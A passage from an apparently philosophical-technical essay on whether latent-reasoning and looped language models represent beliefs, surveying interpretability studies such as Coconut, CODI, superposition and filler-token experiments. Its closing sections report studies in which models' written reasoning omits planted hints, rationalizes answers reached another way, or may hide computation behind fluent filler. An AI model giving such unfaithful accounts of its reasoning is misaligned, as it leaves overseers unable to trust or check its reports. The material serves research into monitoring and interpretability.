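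To remove that influence, they blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's hidden states over 50 versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the untouched model. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while thoughts with different values didn't help.

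These results are also evidence that CODI does not settle on an answer early and ignore the subtotals. The final answer does not appear in its vectors on these problems, which makes sense because its training leaves out the last written step. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, Liang and Pan likewise found that CODI carries out the final step only when it produces the answer. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, however, the final answer, 70, does appear at the end of the hidden run, and nobody has done the same patching on that model.

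Aswal and colleagues patched both designs more coarsely. On arithmetic, restoring a single thought brought back a little of the original output. Restoring all the thoughts together brought back more than restoring the question did. The thoughts can therefore collectively override the question, since every other position still came from the partner problem.

To find the most influential part of each thought, Aswal and colleagues also identified the directions in which a small change would most affect the model's loss, then removed whatever the thoughts contained along those directions. Accuracy on arithmetic fell in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. If a small part of the vector has most of the influence, that is the place to look for the 30. But nobody has yet shown that the 30 is there, and they caution that their method finds where the model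 is sensitive without identifying what that part of the vector means.

Other transplants had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues moved a whole sequence of thoughts from one problem into another and changed only 2.5% of the answers, whereas moving written reasoning changed 95%. They describe the result as a transfer of reasoning plans because the output shifted toward the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, against 30% for written reasoning. That description is hard to accept, since 48.3% is about what a coin flip would give and hardly any answers changed. The model's answers don't seem to have depended much on its thoughts to begin with, because deleting all of them changed only 10.7% of the answers.

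Chang and colleagues had more success with small edits to an early thought, which changed up to 24.1% of answers. But they chose the edits for making the correct answer more likely. The result shows that editing a thought can steer the model, though the edits may not have changed a subtotal.

### From a number to a proposition

If a vector decodes to 30, and changing it to 20 changes the total accordingly, that would be good evidence that the model has a subtotal of 30. It wouldn't show that the vector represents *Carmen spent 30 minutes on crosswords*, and the same studies give some reason to doubt that it does.

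One reason is that the lists rarely include operations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found so few operations that they left them out of their first search. This matters because a model's mistake can be in the operation, as in one wrong answer they analyzed. In the problem, Bailey has some money, gets an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She must have started with $60, but the model answers 140. Its vectors decode to 40, then 100, then 140. The 40 and the 100 are both correct, but the model added them instead of subtracting.

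Dilgren and Wiegreffe comment that the model seems to think that Bailey was losing $5 a week. This is a reasonable guess, since 140 would be the right answer if she had been. But a model that had no view about Bailey and just added the last two numbers would produce the same readings. These lists therefore don't show whether the model has a false belief or is only adding numbers, which a belief report should show.

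The patching results raise a second doubt. A vector averaged over other problems works as well as the original, provided the value is the same. Those problems may be about something else, so the vector's contribution to the calculation can't depend much on the problem being about a team and its recruits. The part of the vector that the model uses seems to encode only a number.

Carmen's problem is also a poor test of whether the model connects the 30 with crosswords, because the last step adds the 30 and the 40. The total would still be 70 if the two were swapped, so a model could get the answer right every time without tracking which subtotal belonged to which puzzle.

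The proposition may still be present in the run. The model can get the minutes and the crosswords from the question, as a reader of "10 × 3 = 30" has to. A vector's place in the sequence may also help. In Cywiński and colleagues' problems, the third vector always holds the result of the first step, so the model could treat the number there as the size of the team after the first round of recruiting. The vector would then supply the number and its position would supply the number's role, as in Smolensky's scheme of fillers and roles. The vector still lacks the operation and the input numbers that the equation includes.

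Researchers could settle the matter by testing how the model uses each subtotal when the two play different roles. Suppose a new question says that each minute of crosswords costs Carmen 1 cent and each minute of sudokus costs 2 cents, so she pays 30 + 80 = 110 cents. Lowering the crosswords subtotal by 10 should reduce the cost by 10 cents, while lowering the sudokus subtotal by 10 should reduce it by 20. A model that passed would be treating one number as the time on crosswords and the other as the time on sudokus.

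Repeating the test with the sudokus mentioned first would help show whether the model tracks which puzzle each number belongs to or just the order in which it computed the numbers. If the two vectors traded values and the costs still came out right, it would be tracking the puzzles. A skeptic could still describe the 30 as "the amount to multiply by 1", but that description would have to change with every new question about Carmen, while "minutes on crosswords" would fit them all.

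The experiments described so far changed a value and checked the answer to the original question. They support the claim that some latent models calculate with intermediate numbers, but they barely test the link between those numbers and the world. If a model passed the test above, we could fairly conclude that the proposition was represented jointly by the vector, its position and the hidden states for the question.

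### Inside looped models

If a recurrent-depth model works through a problem as a person would on paper, projecting its hidden vectors onto the vocabulary after each loop should show the steps in order.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied vocabulary projection to Huginn. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, they found evidence against both structured step-by-step reasoning and gradual refinement of a single answer. They also found that the readings became less meaningful as depth increased. The result is hard to interpret because the failure may lie with the method. Huginn depends on its loops for arithmetic, so the loops must be doing something. Vocabulary projection assumes that a state halfway through the computation uses the same code as a state that is ready for output, but a looped model has no obvious reason to use that code before the last loop.

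The evidence is clearer in small models trained from scratch on made-up facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, illustrate the task with the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Their actual data had 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts, with a separate token for each entity and relation. They trained the models on every fact by itself and on many two-step combinations, but kept 5% of the facts out of all the combinations. A model that could combine two of these facts would be doing something like what Fodor meant by systematicity.

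An ordinary four-layer model never managed it, while models that ran the same four layers two or more times did. These looped models learned in three stages. They first memorized their training examples, much later could answer new questions that combined familiar facts, and later still could combine facts they had only seen alone.

What the researchers could decode changed along with the model's behavior. In the first stage, the model answered its training questions correctly, but the researchers could not reliably decode the intermediate entity (Lennon, in the example). From the second stage on, they could decode it at the position of the first relation, and the final answer followed in later layers. This suggests the model had gone from recalling whole combinations to working them out one step at a time.

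The position makes this reading more informative than a bare 30. The hidden state for "performer" decodes to "John Lennon", and the model has just processed "Imagine". Together, these amount to *John Lennon performed Imagine*, with each part at an identifiable place. The fact comes from the weights, so if the model believed it at all, it already had it as a standing belief. But the model also retrieves the fact and uses the result in the next step, which is what an active belief should allow.

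By contrast, an ordinary eight-layer model got the final answer wrong on combinations of the set-aside facts, even though its hidden states also decoded to the correct intermediate entity. Kohli and colleagues explain that an ordinary model stores each fact in particular layers. If it has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, it can't look that fact up after finding Lennon, because the computation has already passed those layers. A looped model can, because it returns to them. The ordinary model therefore can't use an intermediate result that researchers can decode from its hidden states.

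With longer chains, the intermediate results can be unreadable. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model with 30 million weights on chains of facts and tested it on 340 new questions that took between one and ten steps. The correct answer reached first place in 334 of them, in the first loop for one-step questions and typically in the fourth for ten-step questions. But the intermediate entities never met the test for being readable, at any loop or any length of chain. Instead, the answer's lead over its nearest rival jumped sharply in a single loop.

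The model may have computed the intermediate entities in a form that the output weights don't pick up. Or it may have learned to combine several links at once, which is plausible given that it got through ten links in about four loops. Patching could help distinguish these possibilities, but Lam-Muir only recorded the hidden states and didn't change them. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its two training runs started from the same random seed. Lam-Muir suggests that how a model is trained determines whether its intermediate results are readable, and notes that a different looped design has readable ones on two-step chains.

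One of Lam-Muir's measurements shows how much vocabulary projection can miss. The hidden state kept changing after the answer had reached first place. About 96% of that change was in the vector's length, which normalization removes, and it had almost no effect on the scores. Someone watching only the list of tokens would have thought the hidden state had stopped changing.

### How the readings do on the four conditions

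Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief-like representations are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The readings do best on accuracy. The GPT-2 version of Coconut usually has the right subtotals in its vectors when it answers correctly, and vocabulary projection finds them without any training on the answers. In the CODI study, the correct intermediate values had a high probability even on problems the model got wrong, so some of its mistakes must have come after them. For looped models, the readings are accurate on two-step chains, but the method produces no reading on long chains, so accuracy can't be assessed there.

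Researchers have done very little to test coherence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's check, in which they change the question, is relevant because a subtotal should change when the facts do. But a subtotal should also stay the same when only the wording changes, and these studies don't test that. Li and colleagues found a different problem when they read the same hidden states in two ways, using yes-or-no questions on which Coconut and CODI gave different answers from run to run. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one was well ahead from an early step. When they used a separate prompt to decode the hidden state, both kept considerable support until the last step. Until researchers have a reason to prefer one reading, they can't say whether the model has settled on an answer, or which opinion to test for coherence.

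The results on uniformity are poor, though this condition matters least for the question of belief. In their second search, Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to look for operands one position back in Coconut and two positions back in CODI. Aswal and colleagues found that the influential directions in CODI's thoughts changed sharply from one thought to the next on arithmetic, so a reading tuned to the second thought might well fail on the third. Liang and Pan could find CODI's intermediate values in short calculations, but not the middle ones in calculations with three or more steps. All the successes involve numbers or the names of invented entities.

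The evidence has improved most for the use condition. In CODI with Llama 3.2-1B, changing an intermediate value can change the answer to the one that the new value implies, and a value taken from another problem works as well as the original. This is strong evidence that the condition is met for a number in a small model on problems with a fixed structure. To meet the condition for the proposition that the team will recruit 16 more people, a vector must also have the right effects on other questions, such as how many more people joined in the second round than in the first. Researchers have not yet reported whether a patched vector has these effects.

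## Whether a vector holding several possibilities has a definite content

A vector that decodes to 30 has a single value to interpret. Hao and colleagues claim that on logic puzzles, one continuous thought can encode several possible next steps at once, which researchers call superposition. A written step such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" states one link, so it is clear what would make it true, but it is less clear what would make a mixture of four candidate steps true, or what a model believes while it has such a mixture.

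### The search interpretation

In one ProsQA puzzle, the rules put Alex directly in four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. The model has to find which one leads to the answer through a chain of rules. Hao and colleagues ended latent mode after one continuous thought and made the model write the rest of its reasoning. They calculated the probability that it would name a given category first by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell the category's name. "Lempus" was the most probable, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" was the most probable, at 0.87.

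Rorpus follows from grimpus, not lempus. A greedy search would have chosen lempus and continued from there. A breadth-first search examines everything one step from the start before anything two steps away, so it can reach rorpus without first abandoning lempus. Hao and colleagues therefore read the thoughts as a breadth-first search. They call the probabilities an implicit value function, an estimate of each category's potential to lead to the right answer.

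Two patterns across the test set fit this reading. After one thought, the probability is usually spread over several candidates, and after two it is more concentrated. The estimates are also more accurate for categories near the end of a chain, which have fewer branches left to explore. A model that delayed its choice until nearer the end would therefore choose better.

But 0.33 is the probability of a next word, and an ordinary model that was unsure between lempus and grimpus would also spread its probability over both. The prediction also comes after the model has left latent mode, when it can still attend to the question, so the spread may arise in that last pass and not in the thought. A good control would be to repeat the measurement on the version that has pause tokens in place of thoughts. That version solves almost as many of these puzzles. If its most probable word also changed from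 lempus to rorpus, the change would not be evidence about continuous thoughts.

### Adding up the reachable nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a thought could encode several candidates. (This is Hanlin Zhu's group, not the developers of Ouro.) They treat the puzzle as a graph in which each category is a node and each rule is a one-way edge. The model receives a starting node and two possible destinations, and must pick the one that can be reached from the start.

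They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

The sum covers every node v in V_c, the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most c steps. |V_c| is the number of those nodes, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so dividing the sum by the square root of |V_c| gives the thought length 1.

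Take a graph with edges from A to B, A to C and B to D. Add a node E whose only edge goes to C, and ask whether D or E is reachable from A. If each node has its own coordinate, the thoughts are:

| Thought | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first layer copies each edge's source and target to a single position. The second layer compares the current thought with every source. After one step, the sources A and B match the thought and E does not, so attention adds the targets B, C and D. A filter then removes anything with a very small weight and makes the remaining weights equal. To answer, the model compares the last thought with D and E, which gives 0.5 for D and 0 for E, and outputs D.

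Zhu and colleagues prove that one fixed set of weights can do this for any graph up to a given size. The number of thoughts it needs is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance in steps from any node to another it can reach. For written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth, the best known result uses on the order of n² steps for n nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take 10 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written steps. However, nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question for future work. Their construction also needs vectors that get wider as the vocabulary grows.

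They then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps, to see whether it would learn anything similar. It solved almost all of them. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning got about 75%, and one with twelve layers got 83%. The trained model's thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes, as in the construction.

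The weights weren't equal, though. They favored nodes the search had only just reached, and favored nodes on the correct route even more. The model's attention shows the same bias and how it grows:

| Type of edge | Attention at step 1 | Attention at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From an unreachable node | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| From any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| On the correct route | 2.54 | 2.23 |

At step 1, the model attends to reachable edges and ignores the rest. By step 4, the average reachable edge gets only slightly more attention than an unreachable one, while edges on the correct route still get a lot. Some decline in attention to reachable edges makes sense, because the model doesn't need to follow old edges again. But late in the run, the process looks more like a search that has mostly found its route than a complete breadth-first search.

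It is odd that the model keeps several candidates at all, since training shows it only one correct path per puzzle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified model in which the weights change as follows:

new weight of v = old weight of v + μ × (sum of the old weights of nodes with an edge to v)

The number μ measures how strongly a thought follows edges from the nodes it already includes. If μ is above zero, every node reachable in one more step gets some weight. But a very large μ would put almost all the probability on the node with the most incoming edges, which is often not the next node on the correct path. Training therefore raises μ only up to a point in most cases, which leaves several branches with comparable weights. In a trained two-layer model, the nearest measurable equivalent of μ leveled off after about 125 passes through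 the data.

### Looking for superposition in trained models

These results show that a small model trained from scratch can learn superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for it in larger models pretrained on ordinary text and mostly didn't find it.

They first tested Soft Thinking. Every 50 steps, they ran the 32-billion-weight model QwQ twice, once with the usual average of token embeddings and once with only the embedding of the most probable token. The two runs produced almost the same hidden states (average cosine similarity 0.996), and the next-token predictions decoded from those states in the middle layers were almost identical. In their own accuracy tests, Soft Thinking did no better than ordinary decoding on 500 mathematics problems (96.8% against 97.1%).

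The similarity is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the averages had nearly all their weight on one token. Their mean entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18, which is about what a 95 to 5 split between two tokens gives. An even split would give 0.69. When the weights were more even, the tokens were often alternatives such as two kinds of bracket, unrelated to different ways of solving the problem.

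Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of its predictions fell sharply in the last layers however many tokens they mixed. It stayed high in a copy with random weights, so they attribute the drop to training, which rewards settling on one next token. That seems right for the last layers, but a model could use two candidates in its earlier layers and still predict the next word confidently. Low entropy at the end therefore doesn't show that the model lost one of them.

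Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a more direct test on fine-tuned Coconut models. They projected each thought onto the vocabulary and sorted the puzzle's categories into the correct next step, its wrong neighbors, the final answer and everything else. In a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step led until the final answer overtook it at the last step. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the final answer led from the beginning. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through the thoughts. This agrees with the finding that such models do as well or nearly as well without their thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also take that finding to contradict the search interpretation.

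Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model on the same puzzles, yet they found a probability of 0.33 for lempus. Both results can be right, because Hao and colleagues measured what the model would write if it had to continue the solution in words, as it was trained to do in earlier stages. A model can have already computed an answer and still spread probability over several possible next written steps. Li and colleagues compared two ways of reading a hidden state, which disagreed in much the same way.

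Only small models trained from scratch showed evidence of superposition. In a two-layer model, the correct next step had the highest probability at the intermediate thoughts, but its wrong neighbors also kept a good deal of probability. Training the model on written reasoning first made little difference, so practice at writing single tokens doesn't seem to prevent superposition by itself.

By contrast, models with eight and twelve layers put most of the probability on unrelated categories. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts. But in the revised version of their paper, the twelve-layer model solves 91.2% of the puzzles with its thoughts and 34.1% without them, whereas the first version reported about 62% for both. The 57-point drop shows that the model uses its thoughts, so vocabulary projection may be failing to detect the information in them. The revised paper also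 finds that the width of the vectors affects accuracy more than the number of layers does. This would make sense if the model has to fit many nodes into one vector without overlap.

### One fact about several nodes

Zhu and colleagues compare their vectors to quantum superpositions, a written token to the collapsed state, and the final answer to a measurement. The comparison makes the vectors sound more indefinite than they are. After one step, every number in the thought is fixed, and the model can compare the thought with D and E without changing the thought.

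In the construction, the thought includes both B and C because both are reachable, so they aren't competing possibilities. The natural reading is that the thought represents one exact fact, that A, B and C are the only nodes within one step of A. This is true of the example graph, and it would be false if the thought included E or left out C. A written trace could state the same fact as a list, with a token for each node. The vector by itself is only the list. The question and the thought's place in the sequence have to supply the information that these nodes are within one step of A, much as context had to supply the minutes and the crosswords for the 30.

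The way the model answers also supports this reading. In the simplified model in *Emergence of Superposition*, each of the two possible destinations gets the same bonus, plus a multiple of its weight in the last thought. D therefore beats E if it has any weight, however small, so the answer depends on whether the node is on the list.

So a vector holding several nodes can have a definite propositional content. The nodes are competing candidates only when the question is which one comes next on the route to the answer. The search interpretation concerns that question, and a mixture of candidates could relate to it in several ways. None of the papers discusses these alternatives, so what follows is a reconstruction.

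### What a mixture of rivals could represent

The mixture could represent a disjunction, that the route goes through B or C. On Stalnaker's view, the content of this disjunction is the set of possibilities in which the route goes through either. But adding two vectors doesn't distinguish "or" from "and", since B + C is the same vector whether it represents that the route goes through one of them or that both are reachable. The difference has to come from how later steps use the vector. If the model believes the disjunction and then learns that the route doesn't go through B, it should conclude that the route goes through C. A disjunction also doesn't explain the weights, since "B or C" doesn't favor either.

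The weights could be degrees of belief. The model would then be 33% confident that lempus comes next, less confident in each of the others, and would believe none of them outright. This is fairly plausible because training rewards the model for predicting the next step of a written solution, so a well-trained model's probabilities should roughly match how often each candidate turns out to be that step.

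However, these probabilities can't be degrees of belief that each category leads to the answer. If lempus and grimpus both led to it, a well-informed model should be nearly certain of both, but next-word probabilities can't add up to more than 1. At best, they are degrees of belief about which category the solution names next.

The weights inside a thought match confidence even less well. In the example graph with μ = 1, D has a weight of 1 after two steps, before any rescaling. Adding an edge from C to D would raise that weight to 2, although D was already certainly reachable.

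On ProntoQA, where the answer is true or false, the fine-tuned Coconut model of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the correct answer a probability of about 93% before its thoughts, about 60% during them, and a high probability again afterward. The middle figure probably doesn't measure confidence, because if it did, the model would have lost most of its confidence and regained it without learning anything new. This model barely needed its thoughts, so the result may not extend to models that do.

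The model may also be only considering the candidates, without believing any of them to any degree. This is compatible with a disjunctive belief, since Clouseau can be sure that the butler or the gardener did it and have no opinion about which. But a model that is considering a candidate should do something with it, such as work out where it leads. The constructed model does this when it includes B and then adds D.

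A token with some probability in a decoded list may not be a candidate in this sense. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that, for CODI with Llama 3.2-1B, the top 5,000 tokens are needed to cover 90% of the probability on a typical arithmetic problem. The vector surely doesn't hold thousands of candidate subtotals. In Carmen's problem, −20 may have ranked just below 30 only because the two tokens have similar vectors.

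Finally, the weights might be a ranking of moves, which can be efficient or wasteful but not true or false, like the order in which someone checks places for lost keys. Search programs often use value functions this way, to determine what to examine next. A defender of Fodor could say that the ranking, like the chess program's habit of getting its queen out early, is a feature of how the model works and not something the model represents.

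On the other hand, Hao and colleagues describe the values as estimates, and an estimate can be wrong. The claim "Lempus is more likely than grimpus to lead to the answer" is true or false. The ranking would amount to such a claim if the model used it for more than choosing its next move, for instance to set its confidence in its answer.

The evidence on the two-layer models trained from scratch best fits the view that the vector holds a list of reachable nodes whose weights also steer the search, at least in the early steps. The problem hardly arises for fine-tuned Coconut models on these puzzles, because if their thoughts represent anything, it is mostly the final answer, a single candidate.

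### An experiment to separate the readings

Setting a thought to zero, as Li and colleagues did, removes every candidate at once, so it can't distinguish these readings. But in the two-layer models each node has its own token, and the thoughts can be compared with the nodes' embeddings. Researchers could therefore strengthen B in a thought and leave C roughly as it was. They could also add a sentence after the thoughts saying that the route doesn't go through B. The readings predict different results:

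| What the mixture of B and C represents | Researchers strengthen B a little, then a lot | The model reads that the route doesn't go through B |
|---|---|---|
| Which nodes are reachable | Its answers stay the same. | It still counts both as reachable. |
| A disjunction | Its answers stay the same. | It concludes that the route goes through C. |
| Degrees of belief | It becomes more confident in B each time. | Its confidence in B moves to C. |
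| Candidates it doesn't believe | It still won't say that the route goes through B. | It keeps C as a candidate without accepting it. |
| A ranking of moves | It tries B first, and the larger change adds nothing. | It tries C next. |

Asking the model where the route would lead if it went through C would also help show whether C is a candidate it is considering or only a move it ranks. If the model is considering C, it should be able to answer, which ranking moves doesn't require.

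Existing models can't be tested this way because they were trained on only one question, which of two nodes is reachable. They also receive the two nodes before producing any thoughts, so the thoughts could be specific to that question. Researchers would have to train a model on several kinds of question about the same graph and ask each one only after the thoughts were complete. The model would then have to produce thoughts that could serve any of the questions, and its answers would show which questions a given thought could support.

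## Whether the sentence was only a readout

A Coconut model can calculate with a 30 that it never writes down. A model that does write "10 × 3 = 30" may therefore have had the 30 in its hidden states first. This possibility suggests a deflationary view, on which the beliefs were in the hidden states all along and no sentence of a trace was ever in Fodor's belief box. The sentences seemed to carry beliefs only because a language model ends in a decoder, which turns whatever the model has computed into text. This view is a reconstruction, but much of the evidence for it comes from researchers who worry that traces mislead their readers.

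Someone who calls the written sentence an artifact of the decoder could mean that models don't need text to reason, that the text has no effect even when a model writes it, or that the text never meant to the model what it means to us. One of these can be true without the others. A person who can add 30 and 40 in her head doesn't need paper, but if she writes the numbers down and misreads her 3 as an 8, she will get the wrong total.

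### How a result gets back to the first layer

Attention lets a model look back at its earlier hidden states, so a written token may seem to add nothing. But in an ordinary transformer, the hidden state at position t and layer k depends only on the layer below:

h(t, k) = F(h(1, k − 1), h(2, k − 1), …, h(t, k − 1))

F is everything layer k does, and h(t, 0) is the embedding of token t. Information can travel to later positions, but each move takes it up a layer, and it never moves down.

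GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. If it finishes multiplying 10 by 3 at layer 9, later positions can use the result only in layers 10 to 12. To use it from layer 1 onward, the model has to write "30", because the token is the only thing that passes from the top layer to the bottom.

A chain of computation that stays in hidden states can therefore pass through at most 12 layers, however long the text is. Each written token allows up to 12 more, and so does each continuous thought. Hao and colleagues cite earlier proofs of this effect of writing as part of their motivation for Coconut. Their GSM8k scores rise with the longest path available:

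| Between question and answer | Longest path before the answer | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after staged training | 12 layers | 21.6% |
| Pause tokens, after staged training | 12 layers | 24.1% |
| Six continuous thoughts | 84 layers | 34.1% |
| About 23 written tokens | 288 layers | 42.9% |

The path lengths are upper limits, since many written tokens are signs or parts of numbers, and the models differ in training as well as in depth. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a more direct experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. Models find the singer in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had previously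 got wrong. The models seem to have had the information they needed, but in layers too late to use it.

For some problems, no fixed number of layers is enough. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve by performing many operations in parallel. On standard assumptions, tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles is outside this class. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle can do it, because each new arrangement depends only on the last one and the next shuffle.

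A sentence that a model writes but never reads back can't extend what the model can compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) suggests that writing tokens and reading them back may be one of the ways a model computes. This description fits long problems well, but the model may not need to read anything back when it can solve a problem in one pass through its layers.

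### How much a token can carry

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. Its hidden state contains 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 12,288 bits, almost 800 times as much. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* describes picking a token as losing almost all the information in the last layer, but warns against expecting the theoretical ratio in practice.

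The gap is probably smaller than the upper bound suggests. The bound counts two vectors as different messages even if they differ only in the last digit of one number, and later layers would probably treat such vectors alike. Normalization also removes most differences in vector length, and the model can use a distinction only if it has learned in training both to produce it and to respond to it.

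The token also has less to carry than the comparison suggests. Later positions can still attend to the lower-layer hidden states, so the token is needed only for what the model worked out too late to pass on that way. Tokens also accumulate, so a trace of 23 tokens has a capacity of about 360 bits. Coconut's six thoughts have a capacity of at most 73,728 bits and still do worse on GSM8k, so capacity doesn't seem to limit performance there.

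One token is enough for Carmen's subtotal, since any whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. A vector should have a bigger advantage when the model has a lot to pass on at once. Recording which of 100 nodes in a graph are reachable, for example, takes up to 100 bits, which would need at least seven tokens but could fit in one vector. The capacity argument is therefore a good reason to build latent models for some tasks, but it doesn't show that tokens played no part in the computation of models that had no other way to get a result from a late layer back to the first.

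### Reasoning over dots

The best evidence for the deflationary view comes from models that reason over text with no relevant content. Early tests found no such ability in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which did no better with a row of dots before the answer than without one.

Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer could learn to use dots placed between a problem and its answer. They trained a model with 34 million weights to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero, when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With the dots, the model was right every time on problems that a version without them failed to learn.

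"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes how a model could compute with dots. Each dot's hidden state adds up one pair of items, the next layer checks whether a third item completes the sum, and the final position checks whether any dot found a match. The dots can all be processed in parallel. The model learned to use them this way only when its training included written solutions with the same parallel structure. It did not learn to do so from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning.

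Much larger models now use filler without any training designed for it. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion, on three tasks. The models had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon; give a letter from the name of something they first had to identify, such as the capital of Haryana; and solve a short system of equations.

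| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter of a name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because tokens can attend only to what comes before them. A reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, could also write its own filler. When it followed the instruction to write 25 numbers in order, its accuracy on the equations was 46%, compared with 29% without filler.

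In one system of equations, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164. Brauer and colleagues could decode the intermediate values from the hidden states at the positions of the filler dots. They also replaced those hidden states with ones from a problem that had a different middle value (the 81 in this example). This changed the model's answer 35% of the time. It produced the other problem's answer only 6% of the time, but moved that answer from 236th place to 15th among the model's candidates. The hidden states above the dots clearly helped determine the answer, although the dots themselves did not express anything about ab or da.

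Filler tokens such as dots add positions but no layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows as a fixed power of the problem's length. Brauer and colleagues' readings also suggest that the model uses filler and written reasoning differently. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So writing the steps changed when the model computed them, which is hard to explain if the text only reported a calculation that would have happened anyway.

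Ordinary sentences may serve as filler too, a worrying possibility for anyone who reads traces. While a model writes a fluent remark about crosswords, the hidden states at those positions might be computing something the remark doesn't mention.

### Learning to reason without sentences

If written reasoning steps were only a readout, a model should be able to learn hidden reasoning without being trained on them. Hao and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 with continuous thoughts from the start, skipping the stages in which written steps are gradually removed.

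| Training | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Coconut in full | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

When the model was trained without written steps, continuous thoughts made it slightly worse at arithmetic than having none, and its accuracy on ProntoQA's true-or-false questions fell to about chance. So sentences clearly helped shape the hidden steps in the full version.

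A deflationist can reply, with good reason, that what a model needs in order to learn is a different matter from what carries its beliefs once it has learned. The guidance may not even have to be in language. Lam-Muir's looped model, which follows chains of up to ten facts, was trained without any human language. It did learn the chains in order of length, so perhaps a hidden reasoner needs practice on easier steps, and written solutions are just a convenient source of it. However, the facts were artificial, and a model has to learn much more to solve word problems.

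So models don't always need to write to reason, but an ordinary transformer does when a problem requires more sequential steps than its layers can perform.

### Traces that leave out the reason

Even if a model sometimes needs its trace, the sentences in it might not drive the answer. Several studies have planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the trace mentions it. According to Brauer and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave plausible explanations that left out a bias planted in the worked examples. Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned using a hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

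Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful traces on realistic prompts too. When models compared two things, for example by size, some traces rationalized an answer that the model had reached in another way.

Whether a trace mentions a hint can depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An overall rate of faithfulness would hide this difference. The paper also mentions a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but that comparison covered only one kind of hint on one test.

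An omission makes a trace incomplete, which is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a model gave its answer, but the sentences in the trace can still affect that answer. Suppose a prompt hints that Carmen's total is 60, and the model writes "10 × 3 = 20", then "5 × 8 = 40", then "20 + 40 = 60". The hint caused the mistake in the first step, but the trace never mentions the hint. The written 20 may still have caused the 60. If a researcher corrected it to 30 and the model then answered 70, the trace would be both unfaithful and causally effective.

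It is less clear whether the model believed the subtotal was 20. It may have written 20 only to reach a total it had already accepted. In that case it used the 20 as a step in an argument, as a lawyer might use a claim he doubts. Someone who assumes the model believes every premise it writes would then be wrong about this one.

### When the model settles on its answer

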